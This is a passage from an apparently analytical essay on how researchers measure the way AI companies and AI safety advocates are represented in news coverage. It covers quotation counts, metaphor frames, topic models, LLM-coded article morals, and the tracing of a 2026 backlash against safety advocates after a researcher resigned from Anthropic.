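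Brennen and colleagues are cautious about why researchers with company ties appear in the news. Company press offices may get them coverage, but companies also hire academics who are already prominent. A study that moves company-funded academics out of the "academic" column should apply the same rule to academics who warn of extinction, and look at who funds them. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a commentary, argues that coverage should reflect how two communities shape the discussion of AI risk: the rationality community and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

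Former employees are hard to classify for a different reason. In September 2026 The New York Times cited Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at a policy research nonprofit, in a passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI race with China risks ‘a race to the bottom’, expert warns*. Her time at OpenAI helps explain why a reporter would call her, but she was criticising AI companies. Vicsek and colleagues gave former employees their own category, and their results support that choice: 56% of the articles that cited a former employee mainly stressed AI's drawbacks, compared with 30% of those that cited someone currently at a company. Counting these critics as industry sources would make the industry look more worried about AI than it is.

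Safety researchers employed by AI companies are even harder to classify. Some call for action against catastrophic risk, as advocates do, but their employers may influence what they tell reporters. The most useful approach is to record each speaker's employer and position on AI risk separately, then calculate each side's share once by employer and once by position.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose four articles quote three company speakers a total of seven times and three advocates once each. Company speaker A has four quotations across three articles, B has one in each of two articles, and C has one. All three advocates appear in the same article as C.

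| What the researcher counts | Industry | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Different speakers | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Speakers, once per article | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Quotations | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Articles quoting the group at least once | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Industry's share ranges from half to 100% depending on the measure, and all of the figures are correct. The number of different speakers shows how wide a range of people journalists consulted, while the number of quotations shows who was quoted most. *Gender Bias in the News*, which uses the Canadian tracker's data, follows the rule in the second row. None of the four measures accounts for the length of a quotation or the size of the article's audience.

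If a safety researcher employed by an AI company supplies 40% of all quotations, and the coder counts that researcher as an advocate rather than as part of industry, industry's share of quotations falls from 70% to 30%.

Being quoted is also different from being mentioned. *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* (Tsimpoukis, 2025) used software to find the people and institutions that French newspapers named most often in articles about AI. Between 2016 and 2019, one of the main clusters consisted of big technology companies and their leaders, and another of French and European government figures. These results show whom the articles were about, but an article that attacks Mark Zuckerberg without quoting him still counts as a mention of him.

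### What the counts have found

The best-known British figures come from Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources and academia about 17%. How academics are classified could matter a good deal, since industry's share would rise to about 50% if they all had company ties and were counted as industry. A Reuters Institute press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, misreported the third of unique sources as a third of articles.

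In the report *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat examined New York Times coverage from January to March 2024. Barakat is a researcher at The Maybe, a public interest firm that studies the politics of technology. Barakat found that people who worked in the commercial technology industry made up 67% of those the newspaper quoted and 61% of those it mentioned. People from civil society made up 6% of those quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned.

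Among people mentioned in the coverage, those from civil society were roughly one and a half times as likely to be quoted as those from industry, assuming that everyone quoted also counts as mentioned. This is probably because executives are often the subject of a story, whereas campaigners usually appear in order to comment. By these figures, civil society had a small share of the quotations because its members rarely appeared in the coverage.

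Vicsek and colleagues studied an earlier period, July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 208 articles they analyzed came from The Wall Street Journal (100), The New York Times (60) and The Washington Post (48). They counted how many articles cited each type of source at least once. People currently at a company appeared in 155 articles, experts without company ties in 134, government figures in 35, former employees in 32 and activists in eight.

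They also coded whether each article mainly stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. University researchers describing their own system counted as having a stake.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
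| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that the sources caused the tone. Reporters will call a product's makers when they set out to write about its promise, and other people when they are investigating a failure. The choice of newspaper also affects the results. The Journal supplied almost half the sample and was by far the most positive, with 58% of its articles stressing benefits, compared with 29% at the Post. Across all the articles, 46% stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs. If the three newspapers had equal weight, those figures would be about 42% and 40%.

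Vicsek and colleagues found less hype than many critics of AI coverage would expect. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had failed to meet earlier expectations, and the complaints were more common than the promises. When the researchers read the hyped articles closely, they found that the promises usually took up only one or two sentences and came from industry figures with a stake in the product. Only a few articles mentioned threats to humanity's existence, so the study shows little about how these newspapers treated AI safety advocates.

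### Why the figures do not make a trend

In date order, industry's share in these studies is 33%, 75% and 67%. These figures can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The first is a share of unique sources in six British outlets, the second a share of articles in three American newspapers, and the third a share of people quoted in one of those newspapers. "Industry" in one study and "commercial technology" in another may also cover different companies. In the invented example above, changing only the unit raised industry's share from 50% to 100%.

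Measuring a trend requires using the same outlets, search terms, categories and unit of counting each time. The Canadian tracker comes close to this, but even its results need careful interpretation. Women's share of the people quoted rose from 27% in October 2018 to 31% in September 2020. Torabi Asr and colleagues attributed some of the increase to the pandemic, when reporters quoted public health officers more often, many of whom were women, so journalists had not necessarily changed how they chose sources. Similarly, industry's share of AI quotations would rise in a month of product launches and fall in a month when its critics testified before Congress.

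### The missing category

None of these counts separates AI safety advocates from other people outside industry. Barakat's 6% for civil society would include advocates who work at nonprofits, along with every other kind of campaigner. Vicsek and colleagues' count of eight articles with activists has the same problem. A professor who often warns about losing control of AI would normally count as an academic.

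A Spanish study, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias et al., 2026), comes closer because it examines statements about risk. The researchers collected 2,705 texts from six news outlets in the year after ChatGPT's launch and searched them for the word "risk". They found 547 statements that identified who or what was in danger, most often civilisation and humanity (27.7%). They sorted the sources of these statements into six groups and found that the media, regulators and companies predominated, while civil society had little presence.

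Even García-Orosa and colleagues count advocates under other groups. Their example of "academics and experts" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns that AI may become the greatest existential risk. The media are prominent in the results partly because the researchers counted an article's author as a voice when no source was speaking. The published numbers also contain an error. For one newspaper, they show 111 passages containing "risk" before the researchers removed irrelevant ones and 282 afterward.

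Commercial monitoring firms analyse larger samples, but one such study, Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, compares AI companies and their leaders with one another. Counting advocates separately would not be technically difficult. A researcher could record each speaker's employer, funding and position on a few stated questions, then report advocates as one group, whether they work at a university, a nonprofit or a company. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a claim about industry's share of the coverage but not about the advocates' share.

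### From being quoted to having influence

Being quoted most in AI coverage doesn't establish that industry shapes what people think, though critics of the coverage often infer this. One of several gaps in that inference is that journalists sometimes quote a company in order to contradict it. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% still mainly stressed costs, because the reporters voiced their own doubts. At The Wall Street Journal the figure was 7%, a difference that counting quotations would miss.

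Coverage can depend heavily on company sources and still be critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, including The New York Times, that found reporting between 2020 and 2023 was more nuanced and critical than earlier work had assumed. But in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen concludes from a wider range of studies that coverage tends to take claims about AI at face value. He also cites the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who complains that some journalists put extinction ahead of real-world problems. These views are compatible if they describe different outlets and stories, but counting who is quoted can't show how often each one is right.

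The share of quotations that come from industry also differs from the share that favour it, since executives sometimes warn about extinction too. García-Orosa and colleagues suspect that some do so to divert attention from immediate dangers and hold off regulation, but researchers can't test that motive by counting who is quoted.

Barakat argues that in the Times articles she read, the "experts" on what a technology could do were typically company insiders, while academics and people from civil society tended to appear as sceptics, whatever they were saying. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which Barakat thinks implies that the real experts are inside the companies. The word "outside" could equally be a compliment, since it tells readers that the professor doesn't work for the company in the story. Her finding comes from interpreting passages, but a researcher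 could test it by counting how often reporters call speakers from each sector "experts", and on which subjects. Barakat's reading would look much stronger if the label still went mainly to insiders on questions that outsiders were equally able to answer.

Journalists can reply to all these counts that a story about a company has to quote the company. Torabi Asr and colleagues partly agree. Reporters have no choice of speaker when a story requires a comment from a company's president, but they do choose their experts, witnesses and opposing voices. The British figures give the journalists' reply some support. Nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry news, yet two-thirds of the unique sources came from outside the industry, so reporters were clearly looking beyond the companies.

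The reply doesn't explain why a quarter of the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied cited only people with a stake in the product. A reporter covering a product launch can still call someone else, and reporters and editors decide whether the launch is worth covering at all. A fairer count would leave out the speakers a story is about and compare only the people a reporter was free to choose. It would exclude an executive announcing a new model but include company scientists who comment on someone else's product.

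Time pressure explains some of these choices. One British technology journalist told Brennen and colleagues that at least one email mentioning AI arrived every day. Others admitted to reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories. A single interview can therefore produce a dozen quotations, and a high count may reflect copying more than separate decisions to quote the speaker. The repetition still matters for readers, because they see the same person again and again.

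Advocates can change coverage without being quoted often. Tsimpoukis links the appearance of AI risk in the French press in 2015 to a single open letter about autonomous weapons, whose signatories included Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The letter gave newspapers a new subject, and newspapers can keep covering a subject after they stop quoting the people who raised it.

Money can also affect coverage in ways that counting quotations does not detect. In November 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI then complained to NBC that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter through a fellowship. One of the groups mentioned in the story was among Tarbell's funders. Even a complete list of the people NBC quoted would not include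 Tarbell. The funding doesn't make the story wrong, and OpenAI's frustration was not with the reporting itself.

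## Analysing the language companies and advocates use

Counting quotations shows how often each group is quoted, but two groups quoted equally often can still describe AI in completely different terms. Researchers study those terms in three main ways. In close reading, a person interprets the wording of a small set of documents. In coding against a fixed list, a person or program assigns each passage to categories chosen beforehand, such as metaphors or types of risk. In computational grouping, a program sorts words or texts by similarity and a researcher decides what the groups mean. Each method relies on the researcher's judgement at a different stage, so the methods go wrong in different ways.

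### Close reading of company documents

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", took the top 25 results, and left out marketing and anything irrelevant to safety. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates on policies and committees, 28 were opinion pieces and nine were help or research pages.

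The researchers first labelled what each text discussed, with codes such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations". One researcher drafted the codes, two tested and revised them on batches of documents, and one then coded everything. They then labelled how the companies made their points, for example through metaphors. Finally, they compared the codes across documents, looking for omissions and for other ways to read the same passage.

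The companies described responsibility as something they share with users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that AI has actually caused. The companies wrote a lot about preventing harm but little about who would answer for it. Google took a clear position on legal liability, advising governments to change the general rules only after thorough research showed that existing law had failed. This is better evidence than a vague phrase in a blog post because it addresses a stated question.

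The companies also argued that they should manage AI. OpenAI said it had to work at the cutting edge to guide the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". An advocacy group could hardly meet that standard without building AI itself. Google said that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, works best in the vast majority of cases, but acknowledged that leaving some transformative uses to companies would be undemocratic. Anthropic called for regulation "as surgical as possible". De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as the proper stewards of AI and use the language of participation to strengthen their own authority.

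The quotations support the first half of that conclusion well. The second half is harder to establish from text, because a company that sincerely wanted outside scrutiny would also say it welcomed collaboration. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. Anthropic compared testing AI with monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. De and colleagues think such comparisons make the companies' authority look legitimate, but governments license reactors and aircraft, so an advocate could use the same comparison to argue for licensing AI.

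The researchers checked their readings by discussing them but did not measure how often two coders agreed. They did publish their documents and codes so that others can dispute particular interpretations. A bigger gap is that they read nothing by advocates, so their results describe only how three companies write about safety. Comparing the two sides would require applying the same codes to advocates' documents.

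### A fixed list of metaphors

Daniel Stone, a Cambridge researcher who also works for the communications consultancy Diffusion, has compared several groups of speakers using one list of metaphors. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) describes how he made the list. He took 685 metaphors, such as "argument is war", from an existing database and grouped similar images together, so that attacking, invading and battlefields all became part of a "war" frame. He then revised the groups against 82 studies of political metaphor. The finished list has 49 frames under 22 main headings. "Race", for example, is a type of "journey".

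To use the list, a coder looks for figurative language in a passage, along with other words that extend the image, and picks the frame that fits. In the war frame, an issue is a battle against an enemy that ends in victory or defeat. In the race frame, it is a fast contest for a prize. The boundaries of these frames are loose. Stone's examples of war language include "deploying AI safety", but people in technology companies routinely talk about deploying software with no military meaning in mind, so a stricter coder would count fewer passages as war language.

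Coders have disagreed about the frames fairly often. Diffusion's *Narrative Frames*, a web page promoting the method, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 for the 22 main headings, based on 862 coded fragments of political speech and writing. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that researchers should not draw even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.667. The page gives no figure for the finer frames, such as race.

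Stone (2024) analysed about 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from legislative committee meetings, and added social media comments from the public. He presented the results in a talk at Cambridge, *International AI Narratives Research*. The dominant frames were race, journey, war and building. Industry speakers consistently used the race frame, while civil servants favoured the more general journey frame, speaking of paths and next steps. Advocates and academics used war, journey, building, ecosystems and many other frames, without settling on a shared story.

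Stone takes the industry's consistency as a sign of deliberate strategy. That is plausible, since companies prepare their witnesses carefully, but people who do similar jobs and face the same competitors may also talk alike without planning to. The advocates' language could vary partly because of how he grouped them. He describes them as wanting "safer and equitable AI", which covers both safety advocates and ethics critics. If each of these groups consistently used a different metaphor, the combined group would still look inconsistent.

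The talk contains no frequencies, so readers cannot tell whether industry speakers used the race frame in 80% of their passages or 30%. The method paper came out 19 months later and has no results for any group of speakers. If Diffusion's 862 fragments are the material behind the talk, Stone's seven groups averaged about 123 each, before any division by country. Some of his examples may also be illustrations rather than quotations. In the talk, a phrase from the sample is about marshalling efforts to "combat misinformation", but the method paper has almost the same phrase ending in "climate change".

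### Whether war language helps the industry

Stone argues that advocates who use war language end up helping the companies they oppose. War requires an enemy, and advocates do not agree on one. Some blame executives such as Altman or Mark Zuckerberg, while others blame AI itself. According to Stone, most people distrust technology companies but don't consider them evil enough to justify a war, and they struggle to see software as an enemy. They settle instead on a more convincing enemy, a hostile foreign state such as China. The industry's talk of a race that "our" companies have to win then seems sensible to them.

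The advocates' use of war language and their disagreement over the enemy are the only steps that come from the texts. The rest is Stone's account of what happens in listeners' minds, which he did not test. He cites a Stanford experiment in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics, with crime described either as a beast or as a virus. Those who read about a beast were more inclined to want police and prisons, and those who read about a virus were more inclined to want social reform. This shows that a metaphor can change which policy people prefer, but the experiment did not examine whether people invent an enemy when a speaker does not name one.

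Stone's own findings give some reason to doubt that advocates are driving the public towards industry's view. If they were, the race frame should be common in the public's comments, but the frames he lists as most common there are war, myth, machines and transactions. He also found that political leaders and legislators often use war language, so advocates can't be responsible for all of its effects.

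A simpler explanation for why people think of China is that they have been hearing about international competition over AI for years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was already the most prominent frame well before most of the hearings Stone studied.

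An experiment could settle much of this by giving people a warning about AI in either war language or plain language, with the opponent either named or left out, and then asking whether their country should race to build the technology. If Stone is right, support for racing should be highest among people who read the war version with no named opponent.

Even warnings without war language may help the industry. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, suggest that listeners can simplify "superintelligence is coming, so we need to regulate the industry" to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and entrepreneurs. Their example is Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark is direct evidence about one founder, and Anthis and colleagues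 acknowledge that they did not measure the effects of any frame. If they are right, a better metaphor would not solve the advocates' problem, because the claim that AI will be extremely powerful would still help the industry.

### Three chief executives in spring 2026

Industry speakers were consistent in Stone's sample, but two years later company leaders were giving the public quite different accounts of AI. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* compared three of them in April 2026. Altman had likened AI to the "ring of power", the corrupting ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, but also presented it as an inevitable force like electricity or the internet. Amodei stressed risks, strict guardrails and worst-case scenarios. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described AI as an extension of familiar products that people were gradually adopting.

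This is a reporter's summary rather than a coded sample, and a different set of speeches might show less contrast. Pichai was less restrained in 2018, when he said that AI is "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire", a remark De and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. An analyst comparing leaders should therefore use statements from the same period and the same kind of occasion.

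AI chief executives' warnings annoyed people who wanted AI to succeed. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported in March that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs and said he couldn't rule out that his company's model, Claude, was conscious. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed such statements partly to fundraising, self-justification and ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives consider them genuine expressions of concern.

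Neither the wording of a warning nor a count of quotations can establish why an executive gave it. Better evidence would be whether the executive gives investors, lawmakers and employees the same warning, and keeps giving it when doing so costs the company money. Anthropic raised $30 billion that February, so Amodei's warnings hadn't put investors off, but this doesn't show that he gave them to attract investors.

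Amodei's argument also combines a safety frame and a race frame, which look like opposites. He thinks a company that takes the dangers seriously should get to the most powerful systems first, with strict safeguards, rather than leave them to reckless rivals. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, objects that the safety narrative involves slower development and international cooperation, while the race narrative involves speed and treating China as an adversary. It accuses leading AI firms of using both. One example is a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. The group presents the letter as Anthropic's, though the 1,324 signatories were employees of AI companies.

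The two positions are compatible if someone wants to stay ahead until an enforceable agreement exists. Coders therefore need to be able to assign more than one frame to a passage. If they had to choose one, they would record Amodei as either a racer or a safety advocate and lose the connection between the two ideas.

### Letting a program find the topics

With computational grouping, researchers do not have to decide in advance which frames exist. For the large-scale part of their study, Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, the last from April 2023. From each article they kept only the sentences close to an AI-related term, an average of about 84 words per article.

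A program then converted each word into a vector, a list of numbers that places words used in similar contexts near one another. It looked for a smaller set of vectors that could be combined to approximate all the others. Each vector in this smaller set is a topic, which the researchers summarised by listing its nearest words. The words nearest to one topic from Twitter were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", and the researchers labelled that topic "existential risk".

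The program lists the words in each topic, but the researchers choose the label, and some labels are debatable. They called one news topic "X-risk campaigns" (short for existential risk). Its nearest words include "campaign to stop", "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", so it probably covers the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which is mainly about machines that select human targets. Treating that topic as coverage of AI safety advocates would mean counting a different movement. Other topics contain irrelevant terms, such as "jones_artwork" among the words nearest to "banking".

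Anthis and colleagues repeated the analysis with complete articles and with tweets from unverified accounts to check that the topics did not depend on their choice of texts. The results were similar, though the complete articles produced fewer AI-specific topics and the tweets produced more noise. They also discussed topics from earlier versions of the model with 44 people who work on AI, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. One researcher coded the transcripts.

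The researchers identified three debates in the material, over whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data, whether it is a tool or something closer to a coworker, and whether its development should slow down or speed up. On pace, interviewees who engaged with moral issues usually stressed either the benefits or the risks, but not both. Those who favoured caution talked about racial bias, environmental damage and concentrated power, and several wanted regulators to step in. One AI policy specialist said that self-regulation "isn't going to be enough". At the other extreme, an interviewee considered his ethics settled and saw no reason to keep discussing them.

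All of these people worked in AI, so the disagreement over pace exists within the profession as well as between companies and their critics. But the "slow down" side includes anyone who favours caution. A person can want strict rules against biased hiring software and have no objection to companies training larger models. The two open letters of 2023 differed on much the same point, and a single scale from slow to fast does not show that difference.

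The topic model can't compare industry with advocates because the program did not sort the texts by who wrote them. It shows which subjects and associations appeared in the texts, but finding out who used them would require labelling the speakers, which is difficult.

### Asking language models for the moral

A language model can also read each article separately and describe it in its own words, leaving the researcher to group the descriptions. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used this approach on 12,924 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, published by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the other 4,000 were a comparison group.

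The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article, reduced it to two or three keywords, and judged whether the article was positive, neutral or negative. The researchers varied the instructions to limit the effect of any one wording. Human readers rated the keywords for 100 articles and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' lists of top keywords overlapped only modestly. An article can have several reasonable morals, and a relevant keyword isn't necessarily the one most readers would choose.

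North American articles about AI were more likely than those from elsewhere to have morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and less likely to have morals about progress, prosperity or cooperation. After adjusting for differences between models and instructions, Piper and Pearman found that North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have at least one cautionary keyword. The gap fell to 5.0 points when they also adjusted for how negative the articles were. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting in North America.

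Adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that the researchers were trying to measure, because an article about AI causing harm is likely to be both cautionary and negative for the same reason. The comparison articles are stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because they show that North American newspaper coverage was negative in general, and slightly less so about AI. In North America, 40.8% of the comparison articles were negative, compared with 33.1% of the articles about AI. Elsewhere, the highest figure for comparison articles was 24.5%.

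Negative coverage is not necessarily a success for safety advocates. The "caution" category covers responsibility, ethics, regulation and harm of every kind, so an article about biased hiring software counts the same as one about losing control of a superhuman system.

### When the same word means different things

Even a narrower category can contain opposite complaints. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) coded news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, using a fixed list of seven risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o identified the articles that described effects of AI, summarised the harms in each, and assigned every harm to a category. On 300 harms that people had already classified, the model's average F1 score was 0.90, which is good enough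 for comparing broad categories.

For the United States, they divided 7,893 articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the percentage of each group's articles that mentioned a risk.

| Type of risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
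| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets appear to have been more worried about discrimination than left-leaning outlets, but the two groups wanted nearly opposite things done about it. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

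The category for unsafe and failing AI systems had a similar split. Left-leaning outlets tended to describe safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning ones focused on AI that might cause mass harm or human extinction. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no counts, and the right-leaning group had only about 460 articles. The researchers also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls, so newspapers with many subscribers may be underrepresented.

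The word "safety" itself has different associations in different places. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked at which words appear close to it in official AI policy texts from the EU, the US and China. They used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

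NPMI = ln[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the proportions of short passages that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the proportion that contain both. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 passages, "health" in 50, and both together in 40. By chance they would appear together in only five, and their score is 0.65. If "system" appears in 500 passages, and in 50 of them with "safety", a plain count would rank it above "health", but its score is zero because chance alone would produce 50.

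The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38) and the word for "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. That may be too strong, because part of the difference comes from translation and legal habit. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law.

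Companies and safety advocates can both sincerely say that safety comes first, but they mean different things by it. In the documents that De and colleagues read, safety is a continuing process in which a company tests a system, releases it gradually, watches what goes wrong and improves it. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Learning from release makes sense for faults that a company can repair. Advocates like Soares want to prevent it because they think the first serious failure of a superhuman system could leave no chance for repair.

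Conversely, people who use different words do not necessarily disagree. Stone illustrates industry's race frame with Amodei's evidence to a Senate committee, in which Amodei called for testing and auditing at "regular checkpoints". Stone's examples of war language include a warning that unregulated AI models are "a ticking time bomb". The two speakers use different frames, but they might well vote for the same testing law. Four invented statements illustrate this more fully.

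| Statement | Frame | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| "We'll lose the race if our systems keep failing, so test them before release." | Race | Supports |
| "Mandatory testing would let China pull ahead." | Race | Opposes |
| "Mandatory testing is our first line of defence." | War | Supports |
| "Mandatory testing is an attack on innovation." | War | Opposes |

A researcher who coded only the metaphors would wrongly pair each supporter of testing with an opponent. Coding the position in a separate column takes little extra work for someone already reading the passage. It would also show whether industry speakers who use the race frame are more likely to oppose regulation. Stone's argument depends on that link, but he doesn't establish it in his talk.

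## Tracing a message through accounts and funders

When two people use the same phrase about AI, they may have thought of it separately, one may have copied the other, or both may be reading from a script that someone paid for. Narrative tracing, unlike counting words, can sometimes distinguish these cases. Researchers follow a message over time to find who used it first, who repeated it and who paid for it.

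### How tracing works

The method grew out of research on how phrases move through the news. In *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009), Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg followed short quotations through about 90 million news articles and blog posts around the 2008 American presidential election. Their program grouped the shortened and altered versions of each quotation, then plotted how often each group appeared. Attention to a quotation typically peaked on blogs about two and a half hours after it peaked in the mainstream news.

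Tracing an accusation such as "safety groups are a front for rich donors" takes more judgement than tracing a politician's quotation, because the accusation can appear in any words, whereas a quotation keeps most of its wording as it spreads. The researcher first writes down what counts as the message. "Safety advocates are paid to frighten people" is narrow enough to follow, while "criticism of AI safety" is too broad, because it would include people who accept the risks but dislike a particular bill.

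The researcher then collects posts by keyword and classifies each one, because a search for "doomer cult" also finds people complaining about the phrase. Sorting the posts by time shows who used the message early, and counting them by account shows who used it often, but neither the earliest nor the most frequent poster is necessarily the source. The earliest post found may repeat something from a podcast, a deleted post or a private group chat, and an account that posts fifty times a day may have hardly any readers.

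The researcher can next look up affiliations in staff pages, campaign filings and funders' lists of grants, and must apply the same rules to accounts on both sides. Many people who post constantly about AI policy have some tie to a company, a foundation or a campaign, so finding such ties among one side's most vocal people means little until someone has checked the other side too.

The last step is to compare activity with a baseline. In an invented example, a group of accounts attacks safety advocates 100 times in an ordinary week and 600 times in the week after a big news story. If the group's posts about AI rose from 1,000 to 6,000 over the same period, attacks stayed at 10% of the total, and the accounts were talking about AI more. If the total rose only to 2,000, the share of attacks tripled to 30%, so the content of the posts changed as well as their number.

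### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he said neither company was acting responsibly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, quotes his charge that they were "gambling with our lives" and notes that others had already given much the same warning. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, though that is not the number of people who saw it.

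People began arguing about Coxon's motives almost at once. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the suspicion that he was advertising his employer's technology, but it isn't evidence about whether he was right.

Elon Musk wrote "Seems like a setup" and called the affair a psyop, because he thought a new account with almost no original posts should not reach so many people. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", recounts his reaction. It also reports, from a CNN interview, that Coxon had worked on the wording in a shared document with several friends in the field and had arranged for people to share the post when it went up. Musk was therefore right that the launch involved some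 planning, but nobody has produced evidence of anything larger, and Coxon said he had not expected the post to spread so far.

The messages around the resignation also changed as they spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post the next day. He put the chance that runaway superintelligence would destroy human civilisation within ten years above 10%, but added that the risks from models already in use were manageable. Huxiu maintains that people repeated the figure without the qualification. The article gives no count to support this, but a researcher could check how many posts that repeat the 10% figure also include the qualification.

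### The backlash and the Model Republic study

Criticism of safety advocates rose sharply over the following days. To find out who was responsible, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

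Johnston plotted each line of attack over time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon's post. He also mapped how many times a day each account posted on each topic. He attributes much of the material to a group of connected accounts linked to the industry, the Trump administration or operatives acting for either.

Several of these accounts belong to political groups. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Innovation Council Action is part of a former Trump aide's effort, which planned to spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda during the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Alliance for the Future opposes regulation and does not reveal its donors. Johnston also names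 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House.

The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

Johnston found no industry ties for some of the most active critics. They include the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. Jim Stewartson, who is on the left, dismisses safety fears as industry hype, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that safety advocates want to hold the industry back.

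Johnston concludes that industry insiders and political groups were largely the ones pushing the narrative. He also accepts that many well-funded groups work hard to publicise AI risk. He writes that the charge of running a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

### How far the study supports its conclusion

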